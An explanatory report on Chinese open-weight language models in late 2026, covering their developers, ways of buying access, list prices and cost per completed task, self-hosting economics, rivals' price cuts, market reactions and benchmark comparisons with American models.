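# Open-Weight Chinese Language Models: Price, Performance and Why Companies Do or Do Not Buy Them

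## What open-weight models are and how a company buys them

An open-weight language model is an AI model for reading and writing text whose developer lets anyone download and run it. Chinese companies make many of the most widely used ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax all publish open-weight models, many of them far cheaper to use than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A business considering one needs to know what the developer has released and whose computers the model will run on.

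### Weights, tokens and APIs

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that does arithmetic on them. In training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the numbers until it predicts well what comes next. After training, the numbers don't change. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and each reply costs money because it requires computation on expensive chips. Providers measure that computation in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. They charge per million tokens, usually at a higher rate for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends.

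Few companies handle weights themselves. Their software sends text through an API, a connection over which one program calls another, to the model's operator, which returns a reply and later bills the company. This is the only way to use a proprietary model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, because the weights stay on machines run by the developer and its licensed cloud partners. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, adapt it with further training (fine-tuning), or charge others for access.

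Running the large Chinese models takes a lot of hardware. They use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any one token. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token the model reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Each token therefore takes little computation, but the operator still has to keep all 552 billion parameters in fast memory, however few customers it serves. At one byte each, they take up roughly 550 gigabytes, which requires several high-end chips.

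Programmers have a stricter standard for openness than a downloadable file. Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can inspect the program and rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and the code that turned the data into weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a gradient from fully closed models to models with everything published, and notes that fully open releases are uncommon. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard definition of open source in August 2026. None came with the data recipe that the definition requires. A buyer's staff can therefore run, test and retrain these models, but they cannot look up what went into them and have to judge them by how they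 behave.

### The developers and their current models

Chinese laboratories started from behind. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many of the first Chinese efforts built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The current period began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. Its quality and low cost shocked investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues think users flocked to R1 because it was free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for a lot of work, rather than because it was the best model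 available.

DeepSeek's current model is V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026 and updated on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). The company has announced a larger V4.1-Pro without giving a release date. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale through the company's API on 23 October 2026, and its weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

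Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University that makes the GLM family. In August it published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). It released its newest model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November as part of a paid subscription for programmers. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) does not mention a release of weights, and Z.ai had not yet described the model's design or size. Former engineers of the surveillance firm SenseTime founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021. The company launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, at the start of December, and ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reports that it plans to release the weights some weeks after launch. Until then, customers can download M3.1 Flash, a 428-billion-parameter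 model whose weights MiniMax released on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

Unlike the other developers, Alibaba is a giant with China's leading cloud business. Its Qwen models range from ones small enough for a phone to ones with trillions of parameters. In August 2026 it launched the flagship Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, an article in the state-run Global Times. It launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November but is not releasing the weights, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba has said that smaller Qwen4 models will follow soon.

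Whether a company has published the weights of one model is a poor guide to whether it will publish those of the next. Some firms have moved from open to closed models and others from closed to open. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most outspoken defenders of closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Developers also now commonly sell a model through their own API first and publish the weights days or weeks later, which leaves them as the only seller while interest is highest.

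### Why the developers publish their weights

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that gives one away gives up some of the income. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, companies hope to build a large user base around the free model and steer those users towards paid products, which for Alibaba means cloud computing. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, and in December 2025 the Stanford group still considered it uncertain whether such strategies would pay. Investors seem to like them, though. Zhipu's shares jumped in June 2026 after the company opened GLM-5.2. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, connects the release with a wider effort by Chinese firms to pick up users driven off by rising American prices. A popular free model also builds a little-known laboratory's reputation, which makes it easier to hire,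 raise money and attract customers.

Opening a model may also help its developer build a better next one. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tries to measure this benefit with a two-stage economic model. Owners first decide how open to make each AI model, and application developers then choose which one to build on, weighing its quality, its openness and the cost of using it. Using data from Hugging Face and the models' documentation, the paper estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Since firms open their models anyway, the paper attributes the difference to later gains: outsiders fine-tune the model and build products on it, the owner learns from their work, and the next generation improves and attracts more users.

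The estimate is preliminary and assumes that firms choose their level of openness to maximise their own long-run returns. If a firm opened its model to please officials, or because its researchers wanted recognition, that motive would be counted in the "later gains" too. The feedback loop is also incomplete, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers sends nothing back to the developer. The developer gets back only what outsiders choose to publish, though they publish a lot. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that other people derived from Qwen.

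Export controls are another reason, because they leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power than their American rivals for training models and serving customers. Outside hosts serve users whom the developer could not easily serve itself. DeepSeek charges half price outside peak hours to spread the load. In the Chinese version of its September announcement, DeepSeek (2026) also invited operators with about 2,000 GPUs (the chips that run these models) and a storage cluster to get in touch about deploying V4.1-Flash at scale.

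Researchers disagree about how much the Chinese state has to do with developers' decisions to release open models. Luong calls the approach state-directed, citing national plans that have favoured open-source AI since 2017, millions in funding from city and provincial governments, and provincial offers to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. Meinhardt and colleagues agree that state support has mattered, but they find that it mostly took the form of a friendly environment, and that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help. Their account fits the developers' behaviour better. Cheap electricity helps a closed laboratory as much as an open one, and official enthusiasm for open models did not stop Alibaba from closing Qwen4-Max. Commercial motives explain that decision better. Alibaba has its own cloud, so it has less need of other companies' chips, and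 Jamison and Yu cite research suggesting that the incentive to open a model weakens as its quality nears the frontier.

### Routes to the same model

A company that has chosen V4.1-Flash can use it in several ways, which differ mainly in who operates the computers.

The simplest way to buy access is through the developer's own API. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, shows in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that he could use Kimi on the day it went on sale with one command containing Moonshot's web address, an account key and the model's name. Moonshot accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for one can often work with the other after small changes. However, all the text goes to the developer, and Luong warns of privacy risks where a Chinese entity hosts the model. The developer can also change which model a name refers to. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek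 announced that from 14 September every request for its older V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash instead, at the new model's rates. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash is better on every count, and it may well be, but customers had only four days' notice, even if they had spent months testing software against V4-Pro.

Third-party hosts exist because anyone may run a copy of an open-weight model. A cloud company outside China can load the weights in its own data centre and sell access by the token. The buyer's text then goes to the host rather than the developer, and as a rule so does the money. Jamison and Yu treat the cost of using an open model as the cost of computing, paid to a cloud provider, whereas the user of a closed model pays the model's owner. Buyers need to check who the host is. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, and a customer of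 that service would be using an open-weight model on a Chinese host.

If the service goes down, the buyer can turn to the host and its contract. It is less clear who is responsible if the model produces a damaging answer. The host did not train the model, and DeepSeek, for example, publishes V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which offers no warranty. Sellers of closed models tend to have more of the paperwork ready. Mozilla's list of areas where closed models still lead includes SOC 2 security audit reports, HIPAA terms for American health data and a promise not to retain customers' text, all packaged by default. The buyer of an open-weight model has to get the same assurances from the host or arrange them in-house.

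Self-hosting keeps everything in-house. DeepSeek's download page on Hugging Face gives one command to install a serving program and another to start the model. Getting the hardware is harder, as is finding people to maintain it. Jamison and Yu point out that with local deployment, the user handles integration, debugging and upkeep instead of the platform. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. According to Mozilla, in the summer of 2026 the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored twenty-three points below. Some buyers ask the developer for help on site. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, which keeps the data there and gives the customer access to support.

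A company can also reach a developer's API or a host through an AI gateway. The gateway gives the company one account and one connection to many models, forwards each request to a firm that runs the chosen model, and sends a single bill. The best-known gateway is OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy. Using a gateway means that another company handles the text. The gateway may also choose which host receives the text, unless the customer specifies one.

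The table below shows the usual arrangement. Contracts can change it, especially how long a provider keeps the text and how much it will pay if something goes wrong.

| Route | Who sees the data | Who answers for failures | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer, and any cloud it rents | The developer, as far as its terms go | The developer |
| Third-party host or cloud outside China | The host, not the developer | The host for the service; often nobody for the model's answers | The host; the developer only if the two have a deal |
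| Self-hosting | The buyer, on machines it owns or rents | The buyer's own staff | Sellers of hardware, or the cloud that rents it out |
| AI gateway in front of an API or host | The gateway and whoever runs the model behind it | The gateway for the connection, the provider behind it for the rest | The gateway, which pays the provider |

Publishing a model's weights lets companies use it without going through the developer's own API. Since early November, a company that refuses to send its documents to a Chinese firm has been able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on machines it chooses. It cannot do this with Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba sells through its own API and apps.

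## What the price records show

In the autumn of 2026, a million input tokens cost between 10 cents and 8 dollars, depending on the model. American models were at both ends of that range. Chinese open-weight models fell into two groups, one very cheap and the other much more expensive. The price gap between those groups affects a buyer's bill more than the gap between open and closed models does.

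### List prices in late 2026

The cheapest Chinese models are the smaller ones in each family, which developers sell for bulk work. From 10 September, DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash, with double rates at peak hours (TechNode, 2026). At seven yuan to the dollar, the off-peak rates are about $0.14 and $0.57. Z.ai's list price for GLM-5.3-Flash is $0.15 and $0.50 (Adi, 2026, *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing*), and a promotion halved it in late August. OpenAI also sells in this range. Its low-end model, GPT-6 Luna, went on sale on 22 September at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

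Moonshot's models cost far more. Moonshot AI charges $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, its flagship of July 2026. The newer K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, which Willison noted was the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Z.ai's larger models are priced in between. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 and $4.40 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The reseller APIYI lists GLM-5.3 within a cent of those prices in *GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash Launch*.

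At the top of the range, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the company's most capable general model. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Google's introductory rates for Gemini 4 Argon were due to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

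The table also gives the monthly bill for an imagined workload of a million jobs, each with 20,000 tokens of input (about thirty pages) and 2,000 tokens of output. At GLM-5.3-Flash's list price, the 20 billion input tokens cost $3,000 and the 2 billion output tokens cost $1,000, or $4,000 in total.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One million jobs | Source |
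|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3,000 | Franzen, September |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off peak | Open | $0.14 | $0.57 | $4,000 | TechNode, September |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | $0.15 | $0.50 | $4,000 | Adi, August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | $1 | $5 | $30,000 | Anthropic, autumn |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $36,800 | Taboga, July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 | $10 | $60,000 | Willison, October |
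| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 | $60,000 | Newsroom America, November |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | $60,000 | Anthropic, autumn |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $90,000 | Moonshot AI, since July |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 | $120,000 | Anthropic, autumn |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | $4 | $20 | $120,000 | EconoTimes, due 1 December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8 | $40 | $240,000 | Newsroom America, November |
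| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $40 | $240,000 | Anthropic, November |

Moving this workload from Opus 5.5 to GLM-5.3-Flash cuts a company's bill by $116,000 a month. Moving it to Luna instead, a closed American model, would save another $1,000 a month. Moving from GPT-6.2 Sol to Kimi K3.1 Pro saves nothing at list price. So most of the saving comes from using a smaller model, whoever made it, and is available only if that model is good enough for the work.

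The price gap has narrowed since January 2025. According to Taboga's figures for that month, DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1-preview, its nearest rival in reasoning, cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. The best Chinese open-weight model now costs a quarter as much as the most expensive American models and the same as mid-priced American ones.

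### How hosts compete, and when they don't

The owner of a proprietary model sets its price, even when a cloud partner sells it. Any company that can rent enough chips can offer the same open-weight model, so a seller who charges much more than the chips cost will lose customers to one who charges less. Taboga notes that the cost of renting hardware limited how much sellers could charge for R1.

The effect is easy to see in the prices of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash. Doubleword, a third-party host that mostly handles non-urgent work, lists the model at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, and at about half that for jobs that can wait a day. In early September, DeepSeek itself charged $0.22 and $0.66 off peak for the same model.

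Hosts don't always undercut the developer, though. For the flagship V4-Pro, Doubleword charges $1.32 and $3.96, the same as DeepSeek's peak price, and it charges at least three times as much as DeepSeek for input that the system has already processed. Large models need more hardware, so fewer hosts can offer them, and a host with few competitors has little reason to go below the price customers already know. When Kimi K3 came out, the technology news site The Decoder found that Moonshot was its only provider on OpenRouter. Moonshot has also reportedly held talks about taking a share of hosts' revenue, which would raise the lowest price they could afford to charge.

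Developers can raise their prices too. Earlier in 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output on V4-Flash at any hour. It raised prices in August, and by 8 September DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the model at $0.22 and $0.66 off peak and $0.44 and $1.32 at peak. Output now cost more than twice the earlier price off peak and nearly five times as much at peak. Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which are working hours in Beijing. A company in New York pays the lower rate from nine to five, while one in Frankfurt pays the higher rate for most of the morning.

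Two days later, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at prices that reversed part of the rise. Its off-peak input costs about what V4-Flash's did before August, but its output still costs about twice as much. DeepSeek credits the cut to a design that serves more users at lower cost. The August rise was probably a response to a shortage of computing capacity, though it may also have raised profits, since a firm with plenty of chips would have little need to use peak rates to move customers to off-peak hours. Moonshot had similar trouble in July, when it paused new subscriptions because K3 had attracted more subscribers than it could serve.

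A developer can also raise what its customers pay by withdrawing a cheap model. Moonshot AI announces in *Model Pricing* that it plans to retire its K2 models by the end of December 2026, and The Decoder expected K3 to cost more per task than K2.6, the last K2 model. Customers who want to keep K2.6 can look for another host that runs it, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

### Are the low prices real?

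Prices this low suggest that the Chinese state or private investors may be subsidising them. Luong describes provincial offers to halve cloud companies' power bills. These offers are some evidence of a subsidy, since they would make a Chinese data centre cheaper to run, but chips are usually a larger part of the cost of serving a model than electricity.

In March 2025 DeepSeek published one set of figures on its margins, covering a day of running its V3 and R1 models. It put the cost of the chips at $87,072, assuming that each rented for $2 an hour. If every token had sold at R1's price, the income would have been $562,027, a theoretical profit of 545% on cost. The company said its real income was much lower, because V3 was cheaper, many users paid nothing and it gave discounts at night. The calculation also left out the cost of research, training and staff.

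The hosts' prices are better evidence, because the hosts have no reason to support DeepSeek's pricing. Doubleword charges $0.09 and $0.18 for V4-Flash, less than DeepSeek charged before August. Unless Doubleword is losing money to win customers, which is possible, DeepSeek's old price covered the cost of running the model.

It is unclear whether the price also covered the cost of training the model, which a host doesn't pay. Taboga cites estimates of $5.6 million to train the base model behind R1 and $294,000 for a later stage, but these leave out earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts have doubted DeepSeek's account. DeepSeek is a private company and publishes no financial statements, so outsiders can't tell whether it makes a profit overall. The price of running an open-weight model will probably last, since many firms can run it, but the supply of new models at that price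 may not.

### Why the list price misleads

List prices are per token, but companies pay for finished work, and its cost also depends on how providers charge for repeated text. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far at each step. Providers keep the processed version of that text in a cache and charge much less to read it again. If an agent takes 50 steps and rereads 100,000 tokens each time, it rereads 5 million tokens in all. On Claude Opus 5.5, that would cost $20 at the ordinary input price and $1 at the cached price of $0.20 per million tokens, excluding the fee for storing the text. According to Anthropic, cached reading makes up most of the cost of agent and coding work (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5*).

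*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, lists a 90% discount on cached input. That brings the price to $0.20 per million tokens, the same as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs $0.10. A company whose agents mostly reread their own context would therefore save little by choosing Kimi over Opus, and would pay less with Sol. DeepSeek's price advantage over Opus is larger on cached input than on new input. V4.1-Flash costs 0.02 yuan per million cached tokens, about a third of a cent, which makes it 70 times cheaper than Opus on cached input and 28 times cheaper on new input.

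Customers also pay for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output, in addition to its answer. Adi notes that users can't turn off GLM-5.3-Flash's reasoning. If it reasons for 6,000 tokens before each 2,000-token answer in the workload above, the monthly bill rises from $4,000 to $7,000.

Some models also use many more tokens than others for the same work. Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests and adds up the cost of input, cached input, reasoning and answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on the tests, compared with a median of 87 million, and cost $2.11 per task. In Taboga's comparison, based on the company's July figures, K3's list price was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 generated so many tokens that running the tests cost only 29% less. The proprietary Grok 4.5 had a higher list price than GLM-5.2 but cost 10% less to run through the tests.

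The widest gap comes from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have identical list prices, but OpenAI says Astra scored higher at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. OpenAI sells Astra and chose the comparison, and Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. Even if the true figure were several times 5%, the cost of a job would still differ greatly between the two models. OpenAI also says in the same release that Astra costs less than a third as much as the previous version on that exam, although its token prices fell by only 20%.

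Some open-weight models also remain cheap by this measure. In July, The Decoder reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.04 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 on Artificial Analysis's tests. DeepSeek has since raised V4-Pro's prices, and Artificial Analysis has changed its tests, so those figures can't be compared with Kimi's $2.11.

Finally, prices depend on how long a customer can wait. Moonshot charges 60% of the standard rate for batches of work that don't need an immediate reply, and DeepSeek halves its rates off peak. The fast version of K3.1 Pro costs twice as much as the ordinary one.

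### Cost per completed task

Even the cost of an attempt isn't the cost of a result, because some attempts fail and somebody has to find out which. If a company checks every attempt and repeats the failures until one passes, the average cost is

cost per completed task = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

where both costs are per attempt. Take a cheap model that costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, and a dearer one that costs $0.50 and succeeds 90% of the time.

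| Cost of checking one attempt | Cheap model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.06 | $0.56 |
| $1.00 | $1.31 | $1.67 |
| $3.55 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| $10.00 | $12.56 | $11.67 |

When checking is free, the cheap model costs about a ninth as much as the expensive one. The two cost the same when each check costs $3.55. Above that, the expensive model costs less overall because fewer checks are spent on failed answers. An employee who costs $43 an hour can do about five minutes of checking for $3.55, and comparing a contract summary with the contract takes longer than that. Software can check some work for almost nothing, for example by running a program's tests or confirming that an invoice total adds up, and the cheap model keeps nearly all of its price advantage on that work.

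The result depends heavily on the gap between the two models' success rates. If the cheaper model succeeded 88% of the time, checking would have to cost $19.75 per attempt before the more expensive model was worth buying. A two-point gap on a benchmark can therefore matter less than the wage of the person who checks the output, while an eight-point gap can decide the purchase.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions that favour the cheap model. The first is that each retry is independent, although a model that fails on a job once may well fail on it again. The second is that the checker catches every error. Mistakes that reach customers have their own cost, and the model that fails more often will let more of them through.

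### When self-hosting pays

A company that runs the model itself pays a fixed monthly cost instead of a price per token, so self-hosting saves money only above a certain volume. DeepSeek's $2 an hour per chip is a real but dated price for Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight H800s hold 640 gigabytes, just enough for V4.1-Flash's roughly 550 gigabytes of weights and some working space. At that price, they would rent for $16 an hour, or about $11,700 a month.

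Each job in the example workload costs $0.004 at DeepSeek's off-peak price. The rented machine therefore breaks even at about 2.9 million jobs a month, and at one million jobs it costs nearly three times as much as the API. Adding $15,000 a month for an engineer to keep it running raises the break-even to about 6.7 million jobs. At that volume, the machine would have to process around 50,000 input tokens every second, day and night, and eight chips may not keep up. If they can't, the company needs more chips and the break-even rises further.

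Self-hosting compares much better with a proprietary model. A job costs $0.06 on GPT-6.2 Sol, so a company would recover the cost of the machine and the engineer at about 445,000 jobs a month. Compared with Opus 5.5, it would break even at about 222,000. But a company with that many jobs could also buy V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek, or from another host if one sells it, and keep most of the saving without running a server. For most buyers, the reason to pay the fixed cost of self-hosting an open-weight model is control over their data.

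### How rivals responded

American developers cut their prices several times in the second half of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, one day before DeepSeek released an improved V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In September, GPT-6 Luna came out at half that price, so OpenAI's low-end model had become about 90% cheaper within two months. GPT-6 Sol came out at $2 and $10, down from $5 and $30 for its predecessor.

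Cuts at the top of the market were smaller. Anthropic cut its price by 20% with Opus 5.5 in September, and cut its flagship's price by 20% with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later, OpenAI also cut Astra's price by 20%, to the same price as Fable.

Competition from Chinese open-weight models probably explains a good deal of Luna's price and much less of the flagships' prices. The deepest cuts came where the cheap open-weight models compete, and the timing of the first Luna cut is suggestive. But OpenAI told Franzen that better inference and caching had made the lower prices possible. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, still cost $1 and $5 in the autumn, many times the price of the Chinese Flash models. The matching prices of Astra and Fable suggest that the two American companies were watching each other.

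The price businesses pay has also fallen. Ramp, which handles card payments and expenses for American businesses, tracks an effective price per million tokens. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September 2026, Ramp economist Ara Kharazian puts that price at $0.68, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. This average falls when providers cut their prices and also when customers move to cheaper models, and Kharazian describes both. Some firms had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. However, the models behind the growth in volume were mostly mid-range American ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and Kharazian does not think Chinese or open-source models drove the trend, since few of Ramp's customers use them. Those models could still have had an indirect effect, because a seller may cut prices to keep customers who would otherwise switch to a rival, and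 those customers would not be counted as the rival's users.

Share prices also suggest which companies investors think the Chinese models threaten. Taboga compared how share prices moved after the release of R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, measuring from the close on the first day of each reaction to the close on the last. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times. After R1, suppliers of computing power lost the most, with Nvidia down 17.0%. After K3, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, lost 35.1% and MiniMax lost 17.1%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not yet listed, fell 5.0% and 1.8%.

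Taboga's explanation is based on price. R1 seemed to show that good models needed far less computing than investors had assumed, which was bad news for chip makers. K3 was close to the frontier in both quality and price, so it was mainly one more competitor, and it hurt firms that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also make models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

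Taboga calls this a description and does not try to separate the effect of the releases from that of other news. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and during the second, chip stocks fell more broadly and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran. Those events could easily explain part of Nvidia's loss, but they poorly explain Zhipu's, which was more than twenty-five times Tencent's over the same days.

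Demand for chips has so far grown since the January 2025 sell-off, when investors feared that cheap models would reduce it. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Lower prices led customers to use many more tokens, and reasoning models and agents need more tokens for each task.

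## How close the models come in capability tests

A cheap model saves money only on work it can do. Testers compare models by giving them the same set of tasks with checkable answers, called a benchmark, and often combine several benchmarks into one index. They express the gap between an open-weight model and the best proprietary one as a difference in points or as a lag in months.

### Points and months

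On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary models with 368 points on an index that Artificial Analysis keeps for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Because a 31-point gap is hard to interpret, Raschka also measured it in time. The first publicly available proprietary model to score as high as Kimi was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

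The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, even though the models haven't changed. It also depends on which release date is used. Customers who bought K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API on its first day, 23 October, were 52 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. The previous October, Epoch AI had measured three months and about 7 points. Mozilla found a gap of five points on the same index on 1 September. The closed models then pulled away again. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the record stood at 169 in late October and Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 in November,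 which is an increase as large as the September gap.

Mozilla also estimated a lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long, so the difference in what the models can do can widen even if the lag stays constant.

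### What the US government measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. In its first evaluation, on 30 September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on performance and cost. In November, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models.

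In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI combined its benchmarks with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

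The testers estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the record of which models solved which tasks. On their ability scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%, so a buyer with easy work would hardly notice an eight-month lag.

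CAISI's cost findings had changed since its first report. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability that didn't cost much more per token. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input but a fifth as much for cached input, so which model cost less probably depended partly on how much text the model had to reread. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failures and aren't costs per completed task.

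CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solves school competition maths | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
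| FrontierScience | Solves olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewrites a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive | Solves hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Builds attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matches the other models on tests where all of them score near the maximum, but falls behind on long, difficult tasks. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored far below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote.

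CAISI's method is open to criticism because outsiders can't inspect PortBench and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced the developers' own scores on GPQA, so its copies of the models were probably running properly.

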